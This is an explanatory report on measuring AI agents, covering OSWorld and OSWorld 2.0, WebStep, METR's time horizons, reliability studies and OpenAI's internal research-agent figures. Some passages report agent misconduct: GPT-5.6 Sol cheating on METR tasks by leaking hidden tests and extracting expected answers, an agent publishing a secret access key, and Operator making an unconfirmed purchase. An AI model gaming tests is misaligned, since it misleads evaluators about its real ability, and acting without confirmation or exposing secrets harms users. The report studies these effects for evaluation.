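OSWorld tests whether an agent can use a desktop computer. The agent gets a written instruction and a virtual machine with ordinary programs, such as the office suite LibreOffice, the image editor GIMP and the mail program Thunderbird. It looks at screenshots and uses the mouse and keyboard. At the end, a script checks the state of the machine and marks the task as either a pass or a fail.

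Stanford's AI Index 2026 reports that the best score on OSWorld rose from about 12% to about 66% in roughly 18 months. Later scores on OSWorld-Verified, the version now in use, are higher. OpenAI reports 75.0% for GPT-5.4, up from 47.3% for GPT-5.2 and above the 72.4% it gives for people. By June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 83.5%.

Some of this rise has little to do with better decisions. OpenAI first reported 64.7% for GPT-5.3-Codex, then raised the figure to 74.0% after a new setting let the model see screenshots at their original resolution. That 9.3-point gain is about a third of the difference between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex. Being able to read small text on a screen helps users, but this part of the difference shouldn't be counted as better planning over many steps.

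The tasks are also short. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), by XLANG Lab and collaborators, reports that a person needs a median of about two minutes per task and that an agent typically takes about 30 steps. Tasks rarely involve more than one or two programs, and they reward single, self-contained actions. People apparently still fail more than a quarter of them, which suggests that unfamiliar software or strict checks contribute to the difficulty. A score above the human one therefore doesn't show that an agent could do an afternoon of office work.

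### OSWorld 2.0 and longer work

The successor test has 108 tasks, and the median task takes a person about 1.6 hours, 48 times as long as in the previous test. In one task, the agent has to submit an expense claim. It reads a guide to the company's old claims website, finds receipts in an email inbox, matches them to charges on a bank's site, and recovers the employee's details from an earlier report. While it works, a new email may arrive that changes the claim, and the agent can settle one inconsistency only by asking the user, who is simulated by another language model.

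The tasks are closer to office work than OSWorld's were, but 90 per cent of them come from a small group of trained annotators rather than professionals in each field. The annotators learned the software from tutorials and documentation.

Claude Opus 4.8 had the best result in June 2026, completing 20.6% of the tasks at a cost of about $72 each. The same model scores 83.5% on the older test. If we treat each test as a single task, the formula from educational testing makes the new one about 3.0 points harder. On the same scale, the rise from 12% to 66% on the old test was a gain of about 2.7 points in ability. The gain on the old tasks was therefore large and real, but the step up to longer office work is larger. Either test alone would mislead, because agents appear to have nearly mastered computer use on the old one and barely begun on the new one.

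Task length is part of the difficulty. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, but no model in this comparison completed any that take more than 163 minutes. Agents mostly handled individual clicks and commands well. They failed because they lost track of requirements, missed messages that arrived during the work, guessed when they should have asked, or didn't check the result. They spent less than 7% of their steps recovering from errors.

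### Partial and full credit

XLANG Lab scores each task in two ways. An agent earns full credit only if it passes every check, and a task has 27 checks on average. It earns partial credit for each check it passes, so an expense claim with one wrong amount still earns most of the points. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) defines the overall partial score as the average over all 108 tasks.

A completed task contributes a full point to that average, so the two scores together give the average credit on the tasks an agent did not complete:

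credit on unfinished tasks = (partial − full) / (1 − full)

The table applies this to several agents. The figures for Qwen-CUA-Max, a model with more than a trillion parameters, come from *Qwen-CUA* (2026).

| Agent | Tasks fully completed | Partial score | Credit on unfinished tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-CUA-Max | 21.2% | 53.3% | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | 43% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | 42% |
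| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% | 36% |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% | 19% |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 got about equally far on the tasks they left unfinished. Opus 4.8 was better mainly because it finished more tasks. That matters a great deal to users, since a claim with a missing receipt, for example, gets sent back. Qwen-CUA-Max leads on full completion by less than one task, while Opus 4.8 leads on partial credit.

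OpenAI later reported 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026. This figure includes partial credit, so it should be compared with Opus 4.8's 54.8% rather than with 20.6%. Even then, the comparison is fair only if both agents had similar tools, step limits and judges. LongHorizon-Harness, for example, lets its agent run commands directly as well as click, whereas most of the official baselines work only through the screen.

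Astra's partial score of 72.6% doesn't show how many tasks it finished. An agent could get that score by finishing 72.6% of the tasks and earning no credit on the rest, or by earning 72.6% of the credit on every task and finishing none. If Astra earned 43% of the credit on its unfinished tasks, as Opus 4.8 did, it finished about half of all tasks. If it earned 60%, it finished less than a third. Either would be a clear improvement on Opus 4.8, but measuring the size of that improvement requires a full-completion score.

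### What a final score hides

An agent can pass every check and still do damage. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, an agent uploaded a project to a code-sharing site as requested, but also published a secret access key. XLANG Lab records such side effects in separate safety reports, so they don't lower the score.

A final score also doesn't show where an agent went wrong. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Chung, Byun and colleagues, 2026) presents WebStep, a test designed to show this. The test has 1,800 tasks on ten imitation websites, and software behind each site records what every click accomplished, such as running a search or opening a product page. Each task has only one correct target, so the records show whether an agent failed to find the right item or found it and then did the wrong thing with it.

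| Agent | Overall success | Found the right target | Finished correctly after finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 34.4% | 43.3% | 78.6% |
| Fara-7B | 35.7% | 47.3% | 75.0% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 37.1% | 49.2% | 73.9% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 58.2% | 66.3% | 86.7% |
| OpenAI's agent (GPT-5.4) | 82.7% | 89.4% | 92.4% |
| Anthropic's agent (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 85.3% | 91.0% | 93.7% |

All six agents have more trouble finding the target than acting on it. The three small agents have almost the same overall success rate, but UI-TARS finds the target more often than GUI-Owl and is worse at finishing the task. The two strongest agents also differ in ways their overall scores don't show. On a question-and-answer site, Anthropic's agent was 30 points more likely than OpenAI's to navigate between pages when the task required it, but 6.7 points less likely to open an item and inspect it.

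WebStep can also make a task harder without changing the website. Some tasks contain decoys, such as a bag with the right name and price but the wrong seller, which the agent can rule out only by opening its page. When the number of decoys rose from one to three, the two strongest agents found the target about 90% as often as before, while the other four found it 26% to 49% less often. The six agents performed much more similarly on tasks where they could find the target from a list alone.

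These sites are simpler than real ones. Their content doesn't change while the agent works, and the tasks come from templates, so the success rates may not carry over to an actual shop. But because the sites are controlled, they test difficulty more cleanly than live websites, where an agent may fail because of a decoy, a pop-up window or a redesigned menu.

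## Measuring tasks by how long they take people

Agents complete far fewer of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0 than in the older OSWorld, and the newer tasks take people much longer. METR, a research nonprofit, uses the time a task takes people as a general measure of its difficulty. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) proposed the 50% time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that an agent completes half the time. Length matters because, according to METR's blog post of the same title (2025), agents in early 2025 struggled more with stringing many actions together than with the skill or knowledge needed for a single step. They could not reliably do even fairly low-skill computer work, such as a remote assistant's, although their test scores were rising fast.

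### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with a set of tasks, currently the 228 in Time Horizon 1.1, which are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained and has clear instructions, and a program can score the result. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a typical task of several hours is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals a new problem. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems would not count as a thousand-hour task.

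METR then times people on the tasks. It hires professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents, and asks them to work as fast as they can. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. One very slow attempt raises this mean less than it would raise an ordinary average. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours. When METR has no reliable times for a task, it uses experts' estimates or the times from its own quality checks.

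METR tries each new model on a small separate set of tasks to find a harness that suits it, then runs the resulting agent six times on every task in the main set. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent may have cheated and change the scores where necessary.

Finally, METR fits a curve to each agent's results:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−b × (ln h − ln t)))

P is the chance of success, t is the time a person takes, h is the agent's 50% horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time), and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve passes through 80%, which is h / 4^(1/b). Because the formula uses logarithms, going from one hour to two counts as the same increase in difficulty as going from four hours to eight.

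This is the formula from educational testing, with human time in place of the unknown difficulty. Human time gives the scale a reference that doesn't depend on any agent. METR can then compare an agent tested on ten-minute tasks with one tested on four-hour tasks, provided that tasks that take people equally long are equally hard for agents. METR also tests older and newer agents on largely the same tasks, which protects its comparisons if that assumption fails.

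A five-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people five hours, and agents are usually several times faster on the ones they complete. The horizon is also little help in predicting how long an agent will keep up a project on a forum such as Moltbook, where nobody has defined what counts as finishing.

### A worked example

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists values from METR's data file as of October 2026. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, has a 50% horizon of about 4.9 hours and an 80% horizon of about 49 minutes. The 50% horizon is six times the 80% horizon, so b is ln 4 / ln 6, or about 0.77. With h and b known, the curve gives the agent's predicted chance of success at any task length. The table compares these predictions with those of Toby Ord's original constant-risk model, in which the chance of success is 2^(−t/h), so it halves each time the task length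 increases by h.

| Time a person takes | METR's curve for Opus 4.5 | Constant risk of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 91% | 97% |
| 49 minutes | 80% | 89% |
| 1 hour | 77% | 87% |
| 4.9 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 29% | 10% |

METR's curve is flatter than the curve for a constant risk of failure. Opus 4.5 fails more often on short tasks than a constant risk would imply, and it succeeds more often on very long ones.

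Ord's original model also predicts that every agent's 80% horizon is 0.32 times its 50% horizon, because the success rate falls to 80% after 0.32 of a half-life. The other agents in the data file provide a further test of this prediction. The brackets give METR's 95% confidence intervals.

| Agent | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon under constant risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 h (2.7–10.4) | 49 min (21–105) | 95 min |
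| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 h (3.3–13.6) | 66 min (32–132) | 114 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 h (5.3–60.6) | 70 min (27–170) | 232 min |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 h (3.9–11.6) | 90 min (52–159) | 124 min |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 h (3.1–12.8) | 54 min (24–109) | 110 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 h (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 h (1.6–6.7) | 5.6 h |

The six agents' 80% horizons are between 0.10 and 0.23 times their 50% horizons, all shorter than a constant risk of failure predicts. For most of these agents the difference could be noise, because the prediction falls inside the interval for four of them and about a minute outside it for GPT-5.4. Noise is less likely to explain why all six are shorter, although the agents took the same tests, so their results aren't independent. The values fit Ord's later view that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on.

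One likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ greatly in how well they suit an agent. METR looked at tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, which is close to GPT-5's horizon as first measured. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% horizon therefore partly reflects which tasks an agent can do at all, and does not mean that it has an even chance of completing each one.

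Many users need a success rate above 80%. If the curve for Opus 4.5 held at a 99% success rate, the horizon would be under a minute. METR does not publish such figures, because measuring them accurately would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

### From one hour to twelve in a year

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had a 50% horizon of 60 minutes, with an interval of 32 to 106 minutes, in the results that METR published with its current task set in January 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached about 12 hours, so the horizon grew about twelvefold in a year.

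Comparing opposite ends of the two models' intervals gives growth of anywhere from threefold to more than a hundredfold between the older model and the newer one. The uncertainty about the growth is probably smaller than that range, because an unusually easy selection of tasks would have lengthened both models' horizons.

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, the part of a fitting procedure that discourages extreme curves. The estimate for Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours to 12.0. The estimate for Opus 4.5 was 5.3 hours in January and is now 4.9. The 60-minute estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet predates the correction. If it fell too, the growth from that model to Opus 4.6 was slightly more than twelvefold.

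Choosing Opus 4.6 as the endpoint affects the growth estimate more than the correction does. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came out in the same month with a horizon of 6.4 hours, and GPT-5.4 followed in March with 5.7 hours. With those models as the endpoint, the growth was about sixfold. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left METR with little evidence for an upper limit on its ability. METR's David Rein warned readers, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

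A twelvefold increase also sounds like a bigger improvement than someone would notice when handing over a particular job. On a task that takes a person an hour, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded half the time by definition, and the curve for Opus 4.6 predicts 81%. That is a gain of about 1.5 points of ability in the testing formula, similar to the 1.4 points between o3 and GPT-5.2 on the trips in DeepPlanning. METR's figures for those two models, 2.0 hours in January for o3 and 5.9 hours for GPT-5.2, show an improvement of about 0.9 points. Results on two very different kinds of task therefore show that the models got better, but neither set supports the idea that they became twelve times better at any given job.

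From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.4, but the 80% horizon grew by a factor of only 1.4. Gemini 3.1 Pro has a longer 80% horizon than Opus 4.6, despite a much shorter 50% horizon. The two models' fitted curves cross at a little over two hours, so if the difference is not just noise, Gemini seems better for shorter tasks and Opus for longer ones.

The change in METR's testing software explains very little of the year's growth. METR moved from its own system, Vivaria, to Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source system, and ran three models on the current tasks with both. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was 56 minutes on one system and 57 on the other, and o3's was 116 and 119. This check does not rule out that a newer model did somewhat better because METR chose a harness to suit it.

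METR also summarises the trend as a doubling time, the time the longest horizon takes to double. The result depends on the starting year and the tasks used.

| Models included | Earlier task set | Current task set, January 2026 | Growth per year on the current set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

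METR reused the old estimates for models from before 2023 in the current series. After the correction, the doubling time since 2023 is about 129 days (interval 104 to 158). The shorter doubling times for recent models suggest that progress sped up, but some of the difference comes from the choice of tasks. Moving to the current set of tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which makes the line between them steeper.

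### Agents at the limit of the test

The best estimate of Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon is 17.4 hours. METR added the model to its chart in May 2026 but describes the result only as "at least 16 hours", because just five of the 228 tasks in its set take people that long. An agent that completes nearly every task in the set could have a time horizon of 20 hours or 200.

Another problem is cheating, by which METR (2026) means raising the score by exploiting a fault in the test or using a method that the task forbids. METR detected more cheating in runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in those of any other public model it had tested with the same basic harness. In one case, the agent hid code in its intermediate submissions, and that code revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

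The horizon depends heavily on how METR scores runs in which the model cheats. According to Metavert, it is about 11.3 hours if METR counts cheating as failure, about 71 hours if it excludes those runs, and more than 270 hours if it counts cheating as success. METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust.

Counting cheating as failure best measures what users want to know, whether the agent will do the job as asked. But it may understate ability, since an agent that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. Leaving out the runs with cheating overstates ability if agents cheat mostly on tasks they find hard, because the remaining tasks are then easier than the full set. The figure of 11.3 hours is close to that of Opus 4.6 four months earlier, so it isn't evidence of progress, but it doesn't show that progress stopped either.

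Cheating affects more than one model. In its report on frontier risks covering February and March 2026, METR judged that at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate. Reviewers correct the cases they find, so only the ones they miss inflate the published horizons.

METR has also tried a measure with no upper limit on the score. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent is cheaper below that budget and more expensive above it. METR applied the measure to a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which volunteers had already cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that each further 1% gain in speed takes people about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, though it calls this figure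 very uncertain.

Six models started from the contest's record of March 2026 and could each spend up to $10,000 per run. The apparent gains made by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both from August 2025, turned out to be noise. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%. The highest expenditure horizon was $3,300. These results come from a single task, though a demanding one.

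METR also updated its main chart in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report, METR included much longer tasks and found that some abilities were still growing exponentially. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure.

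### Does human time measure difficulty for an agent?

The human times for the longest tasks are mostly estimates. METR had measured times for only five of the 31 tasks in the current set that take eight hours or more. The times can also be too short or too long. Counting only successful attempts makes a hard task look shorter than it is, because the average leaves out people who gave up. Hiring people who are new to a project makes a task look longer than it would be for someone who knows the code.

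*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong post, recalculated the results with these uncertainties included. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, because an error that affects all the tasks alike shifts the horizons of old and new agents together. One untested possibility is that METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make the long tasks look shorter than they are and could change the trend itself.

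Even perfect measurements of how long tasks take people would not show whether longer tasks are harder for agents by a predictable amount. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* (2026), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that test scores may rank models correctly without showing how much better one is than another. A small gain in score can reflect a large gain in ability, or the reverse. Human time has the advantage that hours mean something outside the test, but an extra hour need not represent the same gain in ability everywhere on the scale.

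*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tested this with results from 26 models on 228 tasks. METR's formula assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Fithian instead estimated the relationship from the data, and found that difficulty for agents hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Outside that range it rises about as METR assumes. Moving from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

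This weakens the long-run trend more than the one-year comparison. GPT-4 had a horizon of about three and a half minutes, so later models crossed the flat stretch, where a small gain in ability lengthens the horizon a lot. The one-year rise from one hour to twelve lies entirely above that stretch. The flat stretch may also help explain why the 80% horizon of Opus 4.5 has risen while its 50% horizon has barely moved. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported an 80% horizon of 27 minutes on the earlier task set, and it is now 49 minutes.

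Time horizons measured on other sets of tasks differ in length but have also grown. *WeirdML Time Horizons* uses unusual machine-learning problems and a language model's estimates of how long they would take people. It finds that horizons doubled about every five months between June 2023 and February 2026. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, and it expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

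METR's curve for Opus 4.6 predicts success on 77% of software tasks that take a person 1.6 hours. The median task in OSWorld 2.0 also takes a person 1.6 hours, but the newer Opus 4.8 completed only about a fifth of the tasks, and other strong agents failed most of those that take a person under 45 minutes. An agent can therefore have a horizon of many hours for programming but well under an hour for office work on a screen, and the twelve-hour figure applies only to the kind of task METR uses.

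### Clean tasks and messy work

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* says engineers and businesspeople share the chart to suggest that models may soon replace a large fraction of knowledge workers. METR rejects that reading. Its tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, whereas most jobs involve other people and results that no program can grade. Agents did worse on the messier tasks in the original study, and their results dropped substantially in a later study when METR judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks.

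Companies can also train models most easily on tasks that a program can score. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on measures that mostly cover programming and mathematics, but warned that harder-to-check work may not have sped up in the same way. Most of METR's tasks can be scored by a program, so METR's chart probably shows agents close to their best.

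The November update included work that calls for judgment. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. Still, Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on this work, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models were also worse than people at rating philosophical arguments.

Records from inside OpenAI give a rough idea of how much the clean conditions matter. According to OpenAI's November 2026 report *Research acceleration*, in March its agents completed 23% of research tasks of two to four hours and 13% of those of four to eight hours. METR's curve for GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released that month, predicts 62% success on a three-hour task and 49% on a six-hour one. The curve falls to OpenAI's success rates only for tasks about ten times as long. The comparison is loose, because OpenAI estimated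 the human times and the success rates itself, and its staff may have used other models.

Part of this tenfold gap may come from differences in the people whose times are used. A researcher who knows the code can finish in an hour what takes one of METR's contractors much longer. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam cites estimates that experts could be up to ten times as fast. If so, OpenAI's three-hour tasks would be far longer on METR's scale, which alone would make agents fail on them more often.

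Naam thinks the gap is much too large for this explanation. He calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the latter for unclear or impossible requests. Estimates in the style of METR's chart are 41 and 33 times as long, but they use a general index of test scores to extend the trend to newer models. The longest 80% horizon in METR's data file, 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview, is about 21 times Google's figure and 12 times OpenAI's. The gap is still large, and Naam is right that nobody should read METR's hours as hours of ordinary work.

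He also argues that real work is improving far more slowly than the chart suggests, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much less between June and October than the trend predicted. Progress looks faster on longer tasks. Between March and October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Ability therefore rose by 1.0 and 1.3 points in seven months, at least as fast as the 1.5 points in a year on METR's one-hour tasks. Researchers may have given the agents different work by October, which would change the success rates even if ability did not change.

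Success rates varied widely with the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

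## Repeated runs, supporting software and human help

METR's curve and OpenAI's internal records both give averages over many tasks. Someone who gives an agent the same kind of job every morning also needs to know whether it will succeed each time, with ordinary supporting software and no human supervision.

### Success once and success every time

Researchers use two measures for repeated runs. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds, as in a demonstration picked from several attempts. Pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, then

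pass^k = pᵏ

An agent that succeeds on 70% of its tries has a 99.8% chance of at least one success in five (pass@5), but only a 17% chance of five successes in five (pass^5). Pass@5 suits a programmer who can test five drafts and keep one that works, while an airline whose agent handles refunds should look at pass^5, because every customer gets only one try.

Progress also looks different on the two measures. If the agent's success rate improves from 70% to 90% per try, its pass@5 barely rises because it is already near 100%, but its pass^5 goes from 17% to 59%. An improvement from 30% to 50% raises pass^5 only from 0.2% to 3%. Someone who needs five successes in a row will notice little improvement until agents are fairly good.

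Tries are rarely independent, because some tasks suit an agent and others don't. The table shows three imaginary agents that each succeed on 70% of their tries across 100 tasks.

| How the successes are spread | At least one success in five | Five successes in five |
|---|---|---|
| A 70% chance on every task | 99.8% | 17% |
| Certain on 50 tasks, an even chance on 40, no chance on 10 | 89% | 51% |
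| Certain on 70 tasks, no chance on 30 | 70% | 70% |

In METR's tests on tasks of around two hours, GPT-5 solved about two thirds of the tasks at least once and one third every time. With six independent tries and an even chance of success on each, those shares would have been 98% and 2%.

An agent that always fails on the same 30 tasks is much easier to work with than one that fails at random, because its user can learn which tasks not to give it. METR's 80% horizon requires a higher average success rate than its 50% horizon, but neither measure distinguishes between these two kinds of agent.

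### Reliability over 24 months of models

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and measured more than their average success. The models range from early 2024 releases such as GPT-4 Turbo to 2026 releases such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They attempted 165 questions from GAIA, which requires web browsing, work with files and multi-step reasoning. They also attempted 26 of the 50 customer-service tasks in τ-bench's simulated airline. Rabanser and colleagues excluded the other 24 because other researchers had found errors in them.

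They measured four parts of reliability.

| Part | What Rabanser and colleagues did |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Ran each task five times and compared the results, the actions and the cost |
| Robustness | Reworded each instruction five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed details such as date formats |
| Predictability | Asked the agent afterwards how confident it was, from 0 to 100, and compared its answer with the result |
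| Safety | Had a language model search the record for broken rules, such as a wrong refund, and rate the harm |

The overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. It leaves out safety because an average can hide a rare disaster.

Accuracy rose steadily on both tests over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's fixed set of tools leaves an agent fewer ways to go wrong. On the open web, an agent that reads a question slightly differently may start a different search and move further from the answer with every step.

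Most models coped well with failing tools and changed formats, but, oddly, several did noticeably worse on GAIA when the same question was worded differently. The agents tended to choose similar actions from run to run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to solve a task.

The overall score is a poor guide to how often an agent succeeds five times out of five. Rabanser and colleagues calculate the consistency of results on each task as

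consistency = (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of the five runs that succeeded. Five successes score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04, but five failures also score 1. The formula is meant to separate reliability from accuracy, and an agent that always fails is indeed consistent. But an agent that improves from 10% to 50% on a hard task drops from 0.64 to 0, although any user would prefer the improved agent. Some of the missing progress on GAIA may therefore come from agents that now sometimes solve questions they used to fail every time. Rabanser and colleagues saw a related effect on GAIA's harder questions, where some models became more consistent, probably because they failed more regularly.

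Two ninths of the score depends on how well agents handle failing tools and changed formats. Most models were already near the maximum on both, so these parts had little room to rise. Another two ninths depends on whether an agent takes the same path at the same cost each time, which many users may not care about if they only want a correct result, such as a refund.

Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how much chance enters a model's choice of words, to zero where they could. This was not possible for reasoning models, which include many of the recent ones. The zero setting could make the older models look more consistent than they would be in ordinary use.

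The evidence still supports the narrower finding that consistency of results was low for every model, and that the newest models did not reliably improve on it in both tests. The version in the proceedings of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning also corrects a mistake that readers found in how the preprint calculated consistency.

One objection to the whole approach is that agents will become reliable once they are capable enough. Rabanser and colleagues agree that an agent that never fails would be reliable, but point out that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tests. The objection is stronger for easy tasks. An agent that succeeds on 97% of independent tries will succeed five times in a row 86% of the time, so ordinary gains in ability have probably made short web errands more dependable. Rabanser and colleagues also grant that consistency isn't always desirable,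 since an agent that produces the same ideas every time is no use for brainstorming.

The reliability a job needs depends on who checks the result. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks can be useful to someone who reads its work, but a poor choice for issuing refunds unattended. Newer models broke fewer rules in the τ-bench tasks, though charging or refunding the wrong amount remained the most common violation. Rabanser and colleagues also cite an incident in which Operator made a purchase without the required confirmation from its user.

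### Trying again and checking the result

A harness can make an unreliable agent more reliable by checking each result and starting again after a failure. If an agent succeeds on 70% of its tries and the checker is never wrong, the agent produces a correct result within five tries 99.8% of the time. Real checkers make mistakes, and in one comparison with human raters, WebVoyager's judge passed 60% of the failed runs. With that error rate, the same agent would deliver a correct result only about 80% of the time, even if the checker never rejected a correct one.

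A programmer can often check an agent's work with automatic tests, and a solver can check whether a travel plan meets its conditions. For open-ended questions, the easiest option is to ask the agent how sure it is. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models had become better at estimating their overall success rate. But an agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks and always reports 70% confidence doesn't show which results to check. On GAIA, models had not clearly improved at telling their successes from their failures, and some of the newest were worse at it. On τ-bench they had generally improved, possibly because the simulated customer's replies help an agent judge how it is doing.

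Retrying also requires that a failed attempt does no damage. A harness can throw away a bad draft of a program, but it cannot undo the agent's ticket purchase.

### One model with two harnesses

GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026 show how much a harness can change a model's score. The test consists of unfamiliar games whose rules an agent has to work out by playing. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported a score of 62.7% with its standard harness. The same model scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's context management.

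Context management is the part of a harness that selects what to keep when the record of earlier work grows too long. If an agent discovers after 50 moves that a red tile opens a door, it can use that rule for the rest of the game only if the harness keeps it in the record. Good context management can therefore help an agent finish a long task it would otherwise fail, even if the model's individual decisions don't improve.

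Counting the harness as part of the agent is reasonable, because nobody can use a model for multi-step tasks without one and companies increasingly develop and sell the two together. A standard harness may lack features that paying customers have, in which case its scores would understate what those customers can get done. For someone choosing a product, the score with the provider's harness is more useful, as long as the same harness comes with the product and works on other tasks.

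The standard harness is better for measuring progress between models, though. An older model might also have gained from OpenAI's context management, and nobody can tell how much without trying it. Comparing Astra's 99.9% with an older model's score on the standard harness would credit the new model with all 37 points that came from software. Even a shared harness doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, since GPT-5 did better than Claude Sonnet 4 on Online-Mind2Web with SeeAct's harness and worse with another.

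The same uncertainty affects the reliability study by Rabanser and colleagues, which used one harness for each test. They plan to try commercial harnesses such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. These could be more reliable than the study suggests, particularly where they can check results and retry.

### How often researchers step in

People can also check agents' work, and OpenAI has published estimates of how often its own researchers had to. OpenAI reported that in October agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks on their own. Both rates were much higher than in March but still below half.

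Many of the agents' other successes needed human help. OpenAI's September report found that people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks of the previous six months. Counting every success would therefore have given a success rate for those tasks more than twice as high as counting only unaided ones.

This also means that unaided success can rise without any change in how many tasks get done. Suppose agents finish 60% of the longer tasks, with or without help. If the unaided share of those successes grows from 22% to 58%, unaided completion rises from 13% to 35%, the same rise as at OpenAI, while the total stays at 60%. Researchers may intervene less because the agents need less help, or because they have less time to watch. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that by October, more than two thirds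 of researchers had at least four agents running at once at the busiest point of an average day. A researcher running four agents might never notice a clumsy but workable approach that they might have corrected if they were running only one.

Agents may also have been doing different work by October. They succeeded on 79% of tasks monitoring training runs, 72% of technical questions, 29% of tasks building environments for training and testing models, and 25% of tasks writing code to run finished models, according to the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

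If agents worked only on monitoring and code for running models, and the share of monitoring grew from 10% to 40%, their overall success rate would rise from 30% to 47% with no gain in ability. A similar shift may have happened, since OpenAI's September report noted that technical help and monitoring had grown especially since January, and agents do well at both. But researchers were also handing over more high-level and longer work, which would tend to lower the success rate. Comparing tasks of similar length removes only some of these effects. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI cautioned that the figures do not isolate a change in capability.

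### Who graded the work

For the September report, OpenAI used an AI agent to decide whether each task had succeeded, and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. That probably favours work with a clear result, such as a program that runs, over work that calls for judgment. The November report used an updated method, so its figures aren't directly comparable with September's.

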